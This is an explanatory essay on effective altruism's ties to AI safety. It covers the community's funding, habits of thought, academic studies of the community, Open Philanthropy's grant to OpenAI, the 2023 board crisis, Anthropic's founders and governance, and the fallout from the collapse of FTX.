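Redwood is probably the closest to effective altruism. Shlegeris came from MIRI, and Coefficient remains one of Redwood's major funders. GovAI spent several years inside Bostrom's institute at Oxford. It says its founding premise, that AI would probably transform the world within decades, was speculative at the time, and a conventional funder of political science would have had little reason to fund it. Hendrycks credits 80,000 Hours with turning him towards AI safety, but he denies being an advocate of effective altruism. His centre is best known for a one-sentence statement in 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear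 war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the academics who made modern AI possible, and the heads of the leading AI companies.

CSET looks the least like an effective altruist project. It is part of Georgetown University's school of foreign service, and its *2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes its work as analysing the security implications of emerging technologies. Much of that work, such as tracing who makes chipmaking equipment, would interest a defence official who had never heard of existential risk. But Matheny had worked at Bostrom's institute before he joined the government, and one funder particularly concerned about AI paid to start the centre. CSET shows that the movement could create an institution whose staff and readers need not share its beliefs.

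### Habits of thought

Effective altruists brought their ways of reasoning to AI safety organisations, especially the practice of putting numbers on uncertain beliefs. When 80,000 Hours announced its new strategy, it wrote that AGI might plausibly arrive by 2030. Early in 2026 it changed this to "within the next decade" and explained in a footnote that it now thought AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, though it gave neither period a probability above 50%.

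Venkatesh Rao, an American writer with many friends in the movement, thinks this precision can mislead. In *EA Safety*, Rao (2026) argues that effective altruists are good at expressing doubt within a model but bad at doubting the model itself. A forecaster may lower a probability from 80% to 60% and consider that modest enough, without asking whether another discipline or moral tradition would describe the problem differently. This is a fair criticism of estimates that nobody can check, such as the share of existential risk that a grant will remove. It is less fair to forecasts with dates, because they can eventually be checked against events.

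The movement's members also brought the habit of ranking work by its expected value. 80,000 Hours defended its new strategy as the right decision in expectation, even if it turned out badly. Its staff choose topics mainly by how much the work would help the arrival of AGI go well, and only secondarily by how closely it relates to AI. An article about pandemics can therefore qualify if AI makes pandemics more dangerous.

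A preference for neglected work leads people to look for gaps, including those left by allied organisations. 80,000 Hours acknowledged that its decision to narrow its focus would leave careers advice on other causes more neglected, and suggested that somebody start an organisation to advise on biosecurity and nuclear security. The same preference helps explain why the field has so many small organisations, since people who hold it tend to found new organisations when they could have joined existing ones. MATS reports that about a tenth of its alumni have co-founded an AI safety start-up.

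The most visible habit is public argument on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Researchers post their work there, often before or instead of submitting it to a journal, and readers criticise it in the comments. Elmore's reply to Hazell, for example, publicly challenged the largest funder's reasoning on a question that mattered to them both. Shazeda Ahmed, a social scientist who studies the field, said on Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed* that members felt so much urgency that they built on one another's unreviewed work very quickly. Errors can spread just as fast, and people who don't read the forums may never see the work. The forum post *Disciplined iconoclasm* recommends academic journals and quotes Tyler Cowen's advice to "publish, publish, publish".

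Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* made a similar case, arguing that researchers who built their own intellectual world had escaped academia's faults but perhaps also lost some of its strengths. A reader objected that most MATS fellows publish at the main academic conferences. The 2025 survey of MATS alumni only partly supports this. Of the 106 respondents in the analysis, about two-thirds reported a publication since the programme, but only about a third reported a paper at a leading conference. The conference share rises to 40% if the two most recent groups, who had had little time to publish, are left out. Successful alumni were probably more likely to respond, so the true share may be lower.

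### Studies of the community

The best-known academic study of these habits is by Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues. They began it at Princeton in 2022 by looking at whom the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried funded, at a time when he was putting large sums into the field. They then examined career advice and web forums, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the result as an ethnography, a study of a group's customs by close observation.

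Ahmed and colleagues conclude that effective altruists, longtermists and students of existential risk have merged into a single "epistemic community", a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. The community's activities strengthen one another. People join through its forums, become convinced by forecasts that the problem is urgent, and find something to work on and a way to gain a reputation through research papers and prizes. They then take jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations and bring the ideas with them. The study found that close networks and shared jargon gave the community influence, but also made it rely heavily on trust and reputation, which could leave everyone thinking alike.

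Ahmed has described a community whose members had mostly studied computer science, engineering, mathematics or statistics, with some from philosophy and physics, and had read the same few books by Bostrom, MacAskill and Ord. But in an interview reported by Hendrix (2024) in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Ahmed also recalled people wearing effective altruism clothing who said they liked the community but didn't agree with all its ideas. Some professors accepted grants that released them from teaching and didn't ask what the donors believed.

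This is a persuasive account of how the community works, but it cannot show how much of AI safety the community makes up. Researchers who start with one donor's grants and the movement's own forums will find people with ties to the movement. Ahmed is also a critic who considers much of the fear about superhuman AI speculative, and the study appeared in a special issue about power in the AI industry. Its observations may still be right, but a sympathetic observer might have described the same reliance on reputation as ordinary trust among colleagues.

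Nobody has a reliable figure for how many AI safety researchers identify with effective altruism, because there is no complete list of researchers to sample from and a survey that recruits through the forums will mostly reach people who read them. Most researchers in the field's early years seem to have been active effective altruists or rationalists. Olvera (2026), a member of the effective altruism movement, writes in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* that many people now join it because they care about AI, and that AI safety is becoming a separate movement. Most of the people Olvera knows in the field work on concrete matters such as computer chips and cybersecurity, and many would rather not be labelled "AI safety". The post on talent pipelines gives this account some support with its complaint that many people on research fellowships do not care very much about existential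 risk.

Insiders also recognise insularity as a problem. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) is based on interviews with 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024. *Big picture AI safety introduction* lists insularity, a lack of independent thought, and too much reliance on theoretical arguments among the answers to a question about the community's mistakes.

### Other roots

Some of the field has little to do with effective altruism. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) traces AI safety and AI ethics to older work on the ethics of technology and to safety engineering, which developed from studying accidents in complicated systems such as nuclear plants. Computer security contributed the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses. About half the respondents to *Expert Survey* (2025), which covered research priorities in AI reliability and security, held academic posts, and more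 than a quarter did research in industry, though these jobs do not show whether the respondents were effective altruists.

Academic machine learning and effective altruism are hard to separate. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a paper by researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, named five technical problems that other computer scientists could work on without any opinion about superintelligence. One was robustness, or how to build a system that still behaves well when conditions differ from those in its training. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) credits *Concrete Problems* with turning the concerns of Bostrom and Yudkowsky into a technical programme. The 2016 paper's authors included Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, the two advisers who had joined Karnofsky's discussion with MIRI in 2013.

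Governments are a newer employer. Britain's AI Security Institute, which answers to ministers, began in 2023 as a taskforce with £100 million of public money. It employs people from many backgrounds, including some recruited from the programmes described above, and some of its staff mentor at MATS.

### Did one community narrow the research?

Critics say that AI safety inherited its founders' assumptions about which harms matter. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) start from a simple definition of AI safety as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They observe that people in the field often use a narrower definition, focused mainly on catastrophes that future systems might cause. The simple definition also covers studies of hiring software that favours white men and work to prevent wrongful arrests based on faulty face recognition. Scholars had studied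 such problems for years before the effective altruists arrived, but they usually called this work AI ethics.

The dispute is also partly about method. *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), an article in *Science*, argued that the prevailing technical agenda could not answer the critical questions and that only a sociotechnical approach could limit the dangers. This approach studies an AI system together with the people and institutions that use it. An alignment researcher may ask whether a model does what its developer intends. A sociotechnical researcher would also ask whether the developer ought to intend it, and what happens when a tired official relies on the model's answer. A field that recruits mostly mathematicians and programmers is likely to neglect these additional questions, even if nobody decides to exclude them.

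Effective altruists answer that nobody else would fund the work. This was largely true of the risk from superhuman AI in 2015, when a few small organisations did almost all the work on it. Donors who look for neglected problems will leave popular ones to others, and it seems unreasonable to blame them for not also funding work on biased software. The answer is weaker now that there is government funding. Britain's £100 million was worth about $125 million, roughly three-quarters of what Coefficient gave to AI safety, security and field-building in 2024.

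Even in the early years, money for a neglected subject like AI safety could pay for work that nobody would otherwise do, but it could also draw researchers away from other subjects. If a professor accepts a grant to study alignment instead of discrimination, research on discrimination loses a professor, even if the donors think this a good exchange. According to Ahmed, effective altruists' philanthropy also helped create a $20 million pool of grants at the National Science Foundation, the American government's main funder of basic research, so their priorities influenced the use of public money too.

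The agenda has since broadened. *Studying People to Study AI* reports that the field took in technical work on governance and the study of whole systems after critics complained, though the spread of AI into ordinary life would probably have pushed it the same way. MATS has also opened a residency of 6 to 24 months, partly for established academics who want to redirect their research towards AI safety. It will take at most 30 people a year, about a quarter as many as attend a single round of the main fellowship.

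## How close are OpenAI and Anthropic to effective altruism?

More than a quarter of MATS's former fellows work at AI companies, and effective altruism's connections with two of these companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, are older than MATS. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, accepted $30 million from Open Philanthropy in 2017, and two of the directors who dismissed its chief executive in 2023 had links to the movement. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes Claude, in 2021. Some of them had associated with effective altruists for years.

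People who call OpenAI or Anthropic close to effective altruism may mean that the company's leaders share the movement's ideas, that those leaders have lived or worked with effective altruists or taken their money, or that effective altruists can decide what the company does. Such control is much rarer than the other ties and matters more. Critics often treat evidence of friendship or investment as evidence of control.

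### The $30 million grant

OpenAI, which was a non-profit in 2017, initially approached Open Philanthropy for money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed a larger arrangement. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) describes a grant of $10 million a year for three years, with no shares in return. Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. He planned to visit about once a week and to encourage research on alignment and future policy problems.

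Open Philanthropy reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, the organisations building AI would have far more influence than those that only studied its risks. It considered OpenAI and DeepMind the two leading candidates to build such AI. A close relationship with one of them could help safety researchers do their work there, make concern about AI risk more respectable, and improve discussion of policy when it became urgent. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this relationship and much less from what OpenAI did with the money.

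Open Philanthropy's one reservation was OpenAI's promise at launch to distribute AI as broadly as possible, which could be dangerous if some discoveries needed to stay secret. OpenAI had since moved closer to Open Philanthropy's view, and the funder described OpenAI's leaders as "highly value-aligned with us". It also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and shared a house with its director, Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy was unusually open about these ties, but they still gave it a conflict of interest in judging OpenAI.

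Hoffman (2017), an early critic, thought OpenAI benefited more than Open Philanthropy did from Open Philanthropy's grant to it. By the count in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Hoffman argued that if OpenAI did not need the money, it must have wanted something else, most obviously an endorsement as a safety project from a funder known for worrying about AI.

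OpenAI's original backers had promised up to $1 billion, but OpenAI later said it had received only about $130 million in donations. Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant was equal to 3% of the amount promised but nearly a quarter of the amount received. If each big experiment cost $1 million and had a 1% chance of a breakthrough impressive enough to attract investors, raising the budget from $100 million to $130 million would increase the chance of at least one breakthrough from 63% to 73%. If OpenAI could have called on the whole $1 billion, the grant would have made almost no difference to that chance.

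Defenders of the grant reply that OpenAI would have existed anyway. With less money from donors, it would probably have turned to investors sooner than 2019, when it created a commercial arm, so the grant may have slowed it down a little. That is plausible, but it strengthens Hoffman's objection, because the less OpenAI needed the $30 million, the more likely it is that it gained the endorsement instead.

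Karnofsky left the board in 2021. Open Philanthropy had planned to review each year whether the partnership was changing what OpenAI did, but the public still knows very little about what he achieved there. That makes it hard to tell whether the grant was a success or a mistake.

### Why did OpenAI's board dismiss Sam Altman?

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. The board belonged to the original non-profit, which controlled the commercial arm, and its duty was to see that AGI benefited humanity, even at the investors' expense. It had six members. Altman was one, and another was his ally Greg Brockman, the chairman. The other four made the decision:

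| Director | Main job | Known ties to effective altruism |
|---|---|---|
| Helen Toner | Director of strategy at CSET | Former Open Philanthropy researcher |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | Had been on the board of Effective Ventures in Britain, the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism |
| Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founder | None known |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer site | None known, though he was a director of Moskovitz's company Asana |

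The board said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave no examples. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed their letter and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Within five days Altman had agreed to return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed.

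Toner gave a fuller account in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She also accused him of lying to other directors to get her removed. Bret Taylor, OpenAI's new chairman, replied that he was disappointed she was still raising these matters. He cited a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which found that the board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

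The same review found that a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development, caused the dismissal. OpenAI's new board commissioned the review and published only a summary, so it is not conclusive on its own. But Emmett Shear, briefly the interim chief executive, also said at the time that the board had not removed Altman over a specific disagreement about safety.

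The most important evidence is Sutskever's 2025 testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors, in which he accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Sutskever had no known links to effective altruism. Toner and McCauley had only two of the six votes and could not have dismissed anyone without him and D'Angelo.

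There is some evidence on the other side. A few weeks before the dismissal, Toner had co-written a paper that compared OpenAI's hurried launch of ChatGPT unfavourably with Anthropic's decision to hold back an early version of Claude. Altman complained to her about it. During the crisis she reportedly told executives that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. Sutskever testified that the board also discussed a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge, and that he opposed it.

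These facts look less damning in light of OpenAI's own charter. In 2018 the company promised that if a careful rival came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that rival and help it instead. A director could take that promise seriously without being an effective altruist. The board seems to have dismissed Altman mainly because it distrusted him. Toner's and McCauley's beliefs about AI may well have made them more willing to risk the company by dismissing him, but nobody has produced good evidence that those beliefs were their motive.

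Many commentators blamed effective altruism anyway. The American journalist Garrison Lovely examined one of their complaints, that the movement suffered from a "strange detachment from practical expertise". The directors did handle the dismissal badly. They were unprepared for how staff would react, many of whom expected to sell shares soon, and their vague statement left others to explain what they had done. But two of the four directors had founded or run technology companies and were not effective altruists, so inexperience within the movement does not explain their mistakes well.

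### The ties between Anthropic and the movement

Anthropic's links to effective altruism are older and more personal than OpenAI's. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, summarises a *New York Times* investigation that traced Dario Amodei's involvement back to 2008, when he took an interest in GiveWell. Shultz's newsletter is hostile to the movement, but much of the evidence is in Amodei's own words. In a 2010 guest post for GiveWell, he explained how he was deciding whether to give $10,000 to a charity that treated adults with tuberculosis or one that vaccinated children in Africa. He leaned towards the tuberculosis charity because he thought an adult's death was perhaps two or three times as bad as an infant's, though he later changed his mind. This way of comparing charities is uncommon outside effective altruism.

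Several of the other founders also took a strong interest in effective altruism when they shared a house in San Francisco, according to the same investigation. Amodei became a close friend of Karnofsky, whom Daniela Amodei married in 2017. The couple's wedding website described them as "both excited about effective altruism". Karnofsky has since joined Anthropic, which his wife helps to run. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic* lists him as a notable hire for responsible scaling, the company's policy of adopting stronger precautions as its models become more capable. He also co-founded GiveWell, headed the largest funder of AI safety, and served as a director of OpenAI.

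*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community and many from effective altruism. The company has since grown to more than 5,000 people, so its early staff are now a small minority, although they include the founders and probably other senior people.

Effective altruists and their allies also supplied much of Anthropic's early money. Jaan Tallinn led the first investment round in 2021, which raised $124 million, and Moskovitz took part. Sam Bankman-Fried led the second, which raised $580 million, and his stake later became an asset in the FTX bankruptcy. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) cites *Time* magazine's finding of deep ties between the movement and Anthropic's early staff and funders.

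The two rounds came to $704 million, less than 1% of the $81 billion that Anthropic raised when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. They mattered more than that percentage suggests, because a new company with no product has few other sources of money. But an early investor cannot now threaten to close Anthropic by withholding funds. Money is also likely to flow the other way as the founders and staff give away their shares.

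### Who controls Anthropic?

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to keep the company from putting profit ahead of its mission. The trustees own no personal shares in the company, but they hold a special class of stock that lets them elect directors. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, its board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search.

All five had some connection with effective altruism or its funders, but to widely varying degrees. Zachary Robinson was running the American branch of Effective Ventures, and later became head of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Christiano had advised Open Philanthropy and been Karnofsky's housemate. Jason Matheny had worked at Bostrom's institute and founded CSET with Open Philanthropy's money. Kanika Bahl and Neil Buddy Shah led Evidence Action and the Clinton Health Access Initiative, global health charities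 that have received grants on GiveWell's recommendation. Accepting money for clean water or vaccines doesn't imply a view about AI, so it would be misleading to count Bahl and Shah in the same way as Robinson.

Anthropic had no obligation to consult the effective altruism movement about any of the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who helped write the trust's rules as the company's outside lawyers, explain them in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose new trustees themselves, after consulting Anthropic's directors and chief executive. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent.

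The trust has since moved away from effective altruism. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Robinson and Bahl had finished their terms and that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, had joined. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis, joined later. Anthropic lists the other trustees at that point as Shah, Cuéllar and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. Only Shah remains from the original five.

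The trust's power is also limited. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, confirms that the trust can elect most of the board. On most other matters, the founders' joint vote of 50.1% prevails. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, an American writer who follows AI closely, says he thinks this leaves the founders largely in charge for as long as enough of them remain. He adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He thinks the trust's members look like a good group to oversee a company, but not to oversee AI safety.

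Effective altruists as a group have no formal control over Anthropic. Any influence the movement has on the company's decisions comes mainly through the founders' beliefs.

### "I don't identify with that terminology"

Anthropic co-founders Daniela and Dario Amodei say they are not effective altruists. Daniela told *Wired* in 2025 that she didn't "identify with that terminology", adding that she was no expert on the movement and that the term seemed a bit outdated. Dario told the *New York Times* in 2023 that he did not consider himself an effective altruist, though he was "very sympathetic to a lot of it". Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, quote Amanda Askell, a philosopher who joined Anthropic early and helps shape Claude's character, as saying that effective altruism is "not a theme of the organization".

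Dario Amodei's answer is the most convincing of these because it fits his history. His sister's is harder to accept fully. She was excited about effective altruism in 2017 and may have lost interest by 2025, but she is married to a co-founder of GiveWell and must know more about it than most people. Anthropic also has an obvious reason to distance itself from the movement, since the FTX scandal damaged the movement's reputation and President Trump's allies now use it against Dario Amodei.

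Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist who became one of the movement's fiercest critics, draws the opposite conclusion from the same history. In *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization", arguing that Dario Amodei was among the first effective altruists. This is weak evidence, because a company with 5,000 employees and a trillion-dollar valuation does many things that have no basis in effective altruism, and its founders' interests in 2010 don't show how they would vote today.

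The four kinds of closeness give a more accurate picture:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Shared ideas | A founding mission to make AI safe and widely beneficial | Fear of an AI catastrophe, and an interest in effective giving |
| Personal history | Mostly among people who have left | Strong among the founders and early staff |
| Money | A $30 million gift in 2017 | Early investments, with large donations from staff now likely |
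| Control | One director from 2017, and two of six in November 2023 | No formal power, though several early trustees had close ties |

OpenAI once gave people from the effective altruism movement real power over its management, but they later lost it. Anthropic has much more in common with the movement but has never let it appoint anyone.

### Building AI in order to make it safe

Both relationships depended on the belief that people who fear AI should help to build it. Anthropic gave two main reasons for this when it described its trust. The first was that good safety research requires access to the most capable models, which are very expensive, so a company needs commercial success to pay for them. The second was that a successful company can start a "race to the top", in which its rivals copy its precautions to avoid looking careless. Morley and colleagues give a stronger version of the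 founders' view, that Anthropic can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales.

The obvious danger of another capable AI company is that it makes the others hurry. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who once co-led Google's research on the ethics of AI, made this charge against the whole movement in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'* (2022). She wrote that effective altruists were creating a race to spread harmful systems "ironically in the name of" making AI safe. Before he joined Anthropic, Karnofsky accepted part of this, agreeing that faster progress in AI is bad if everything else stays the same, because it leaves less time to prepare.

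An invented example shows how the two effects compete. Suppose that without a cautious company the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10%. A cautious company then enters. It has a 30% chance of building the system that matters most, and if it does, its care reduces the risk to 6%. The overall risk is now

0.3 × 6% + 0.7 × 10% = 8.8%

But stronger competition leaves every company less time for testing. If this multiplies all the risks by more than about 1.14, the total is above 10% again, and the cautious company has made the world more dangerous. If the race to the top works, and rivals copy enough precautions to reduce their own risk from 10% to 9%, the total before allowing for competition falls to 8.1%. Competition would then have to multiply the risks by more than 1.23 to cancel the benefit.

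Nobody has measured any of these numbers, so people base their estimates on their opinion of the company. Supporters tend to assume that the race would be nearly as fast without Anthropic and that its precautions are much better than its rivals', while critics assume the reverse. The argument also becomes weaker as more companies use it, since each new careful competitor adds to the pressure but is less likely to be the one whose precautions make a difference.

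Both sides can find support in this history. Open Philanthropy joined OpenAI's board to make the company more careful. Within four years, Dario Amodei and six colleagues had left to found Anthropic, mainly because they did not trust OpenAI's leaders to take safety seriously, according to former employees who spoke to Nolan. In 2024 Sutskever also left and founded Safe Superintelligence, so distrust of OpenAI has twice helped to produce another AI company. On the other hand, Anthropic held back an early version of Claude in 2022, and it was an OpenAI launch that set off the commercial race. The movement's money had helped OpenAI reach that point, though Microsoft's later investments were several hundred times as large.

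Anthropic's plans now make it harder to sustain its founders' original argument that competing was a way to study dangerous systems. Mowshowitz interprets its 2026 filing to mean that the core of its business is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Researchers call this process recursive self-improvement, and it is what many people in AI safety fear most. If Anthropic must also be among the first to automate AI research, the need to compete could justify almost any risk.

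### The break with former allies

By the time Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, some of its former supporters were protesting against it. More than 100 demonstrators gathered at its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. One of them was Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September over safety. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who now helps set standards for AI companies, told Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was "the most likely company to get everyone killed".

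Adler was describing his acquaintances, and nobody has surveyed the field on the question, but the discontent clearly extends beyond his circle. The day before the sale, the Center for AI Safety published the MisAnthropic Statement, a public statement it had organised against Anthropic's risk-taking. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, the centre's newsletter, report over 1,000 signatories, including winners of the Nobel Prize, the Turing Award and the Fields Medal. Anthropic's success may explain some of the anger. People worry most about the companies with the most capable models, and they hold a company that claims to be careful to a higher standard.

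Anthropic's spokesperson told Nolan that the company had set out to show that careful development could succeed commercially, and to make safety "something on which AI companies compete", and that it remained true to that vision. Robinson, who served on the trust for more than two years, said as he left that he was impressed by how well the commitment to safety had endured as the company grew. He had good access to the facts, but he was speaking in Anthropic's own announcement, where departing trustees rarely criticise the company. Three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic, however, told Nolan that it had sometimes struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it expanded.

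Jan Leike led OpenAI's research on aligning very capable systems until May 2024, when he resigned and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He then joined Anthropic. He had seen an AI company's promises fail up close and still thought another AI company was the best place for his research. His choice is evidence that some well-informed people find the argument for working inside AI companies persuasive, though they are also paid to work there.

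Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, credits the company with a relatively strong safety culture but still considers it inadequate. His argument suggests that sensible people disagree so sharply about Anthropic because they differ on how hard AI safety is. If it is a hard problem that careful engineers can solve with Anthropic's present methods, having Anthropic at the frontier is very good. If the problem is much harder, being more careful than OpenAI will not be enough, and the difference between the companies matters less than whether anyone can make them all stop.

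### Is the movement too close to object?

In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Connor Williams (2026) argues that effective altruists can no longer help stop the AI industry because they are too entangled with its companies and too willing to let AI systems take charge of the future. Williams wants humanists to take the lead instead. The article appeared in the online magazine *AI Frontiers* on the day of Anthropic's share sale.

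The first half of this claim could be true even if effective altruists are sincere and control no company. Someone whose spouse, friends and former students work at Anthropic will find it painful to call the company reckless. A charity that hopes for donations from Anthropic employees has a financial reason to be polite. Training programmes send many of their graduates to AI companies, and if they decided the work was wrong, they would have to explain themselves to those graduates. Such conflicts are common in any field that has close ties to an industry, and medicine and banking have rules for them because good intentions are not enough.

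It is less clear that the movement would try to stop the industry without these ties. Many effective altruists want AI companies to be made safer rather than closed, and Open Philanthropy said in 2017 that it expected AI's effects to be good on the whole. Working with the companies follows from these beliefs. Williams's charge applies better to people who think the race is intolerably dangerous but keep quiet about the companies their friends work for.

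Some people do speak out. Holly Elmore argued publicly with Open Philanthropy staff about training people for Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety, which led the statement against the company, got its early funding from Open Philanthropy, so the movement's largest funder has also funded some of the industry's loudest critics. But the center's head, Dan Hendrycks, denies being one of the movement's advocates, and may be closer to the kind of leader Williams has in mind.

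## What did the collapse of FTX do to effective altruism and AI safety?

Effective altruists had already been hurt by growing close to a company run by their friends. Sam Bankman-Fried, who led Anthropic's second investment round, was for a few years the most successful person ever to follow the movement's career advice. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt in November 2022, after more than $8 billion of its customers' money had disappeared. AI safety organisations lost grants they were counting on, and some of their hosts and funders had to pay money back. Members' trust in their leaders also fell and had not recovered a year later.

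### The trader who earned to give

MacAskill met Bankman-Fried in 2013, when Bankman-Fried was a student with utilitarian views at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. MacAskill persuaded him that he could do more good by earning to give in finance, and Bankman-Fried joined Jane Street, a trading firm. In autumn 2017 he and Tara Mac Aulay, a former chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism, started Alameda Research to trade cryptocurrency and donate half the profits.

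TIME's 2023 investigation *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* shows how much the movement helped Alameda get started. Almost all of the firm's early staff were effective altruists. Luke Ding, a former currency trader who donated to the movement's causes, invested $6 million, and Jaan Tallinn lent the firm cryptocurrency worth $110 million. People who worked there thought that raising a similar amount elsewhere would have taken months and come with worse terms.

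Bankman-Fried founded FTX in 2019, and by early 2022 *Forbes* estimated his fortune at $24 billion. He seemed to prove that earning to give could work on a very large scale. One FTX advertisement showed his photograph with a statement that he was in crypto to make "the biggest global impact for good". MacAskill called himself "remarkably aligned with Sam" on the 80,000 Hours podcast that year. He also offered to introduce Bankman-Fried to Elon Musk, who was buying Twitter. MacAskill replied "Very much so!" when Musk asked whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried.

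### The Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund opened in late February 2022 to improve humanity's long-term prospects. The philosopher Nick Beckstead ran it, and MacAskill was an unpaid adviser. Its June 2022 update lists 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. AI received $20 million in 76 grants, less than biological risks and recovery from catastrophe ($30 million) or effective altruism ($34 million).

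The staff wanted to test different ways of giving money away quickly:

| Method | How it worked | Grants and investments | Total | Of which AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | The fund gave more than 100 people budgets of their own, from $100,000 to a few million dollars | 168 | $31 million | $11 million in 60 grants |
| Open call | Anyone could apply within three weeks, and about 4% of over 1,700 applicants succeeded | 69 | $26 million | $5 million in 15 grants |
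| Staff-led | The fund's staff found the projects | 25 | $73 million | about $4 million in one grant |

Most AI grants came from the regrantors. The staff checked their proposals mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community, and usually answered within 72 hours. Some grants gave a student $3,000 to $20,000 for a summer of research, mostly on AI safety. One regrantor gave $5 million to Ought, which was building a research assistant out of language models. Through the open call, Lionel Levine, a Cornell mathematician, received $1.5 million for alignment research.

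The fund's staff had hoped that the open call would attract technology entrepreneurs from outside the movement. Few applied, and most of the applications the staff liked were from effective altruists or people already working on the fund's causes. The regranting also relied on personal networks, though the staff thought it had found many projects they would otherwise have missed.

The fund gave $20 million for AI in four months, a pace of $60 million a year. That was a lot for a field of about 400 people, who would have cost $80 million a year at $200,000 each. But Bankman-Fried's companies FTX and Alameda spent $500 million on a stake in Anthropic, 25 times what the fund had given to all its AI grantees by June.

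### November 2022

On 2 November 2022 the news site CoinDesk reported that much of Alameda's wealth consisted of a token that FTX had created. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX could not pay them because Alameda had been spending their deposits. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. John Ray, who took over to manage the bankruptcy, wrote that he had never "seen such a complete failure of corporate controls" (Semafor, *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018*). A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud, conspiracy and money laundering, and he is serving a 25-year sentence (Charity Times, *Charity backed by crypto currency fraudster cleared of mismanaging conflicts of interest*).

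### What AI safety lost

The Future Fund's staff resigned that week and warned that many promised grants would probably never arrive. In June they had expected to make another $25 million of grants soon, and regrantors still had at least $69 million to spend. The fund paid out just over $160 million in total, according to TIME, so much of the money people expected that summer cannot have reached them.

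Effective Ventures was the legal parent of the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours and about ten other projects, and also housed BlueDot Impact and GovAI. In *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures*, Robinson (2024) admits that in 2022 some of its projects spent money that FTX had promised but not paid, using up reserves that belonged to no particular project. Robinson took over the American branch in January 2023, when the group was in a financial crisis.

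Other funders replaced some of the lost funding. Open Philanthropy gave $753,162 to help individual grantees of the Future Fund change their career plans, and supported some of the affected organisations separately. This made the field more dependent on Open Philanthropy, just after the field had seemed about to gain a second very large donor.

People who had already received their grants risked having to return them. When a company goes bankrupt, the managers of its estate can often sue to recover gifts it made beforehand and use them to repay creditors. In December 2023, Effective Ventures announced in *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV* that its British and American branches had paid the FTX estate $26,786,503, everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. BlueDot and GovAI shared that risk because Effective Ventures was their legal parent, whether or not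 they had taken FTX money themselves.

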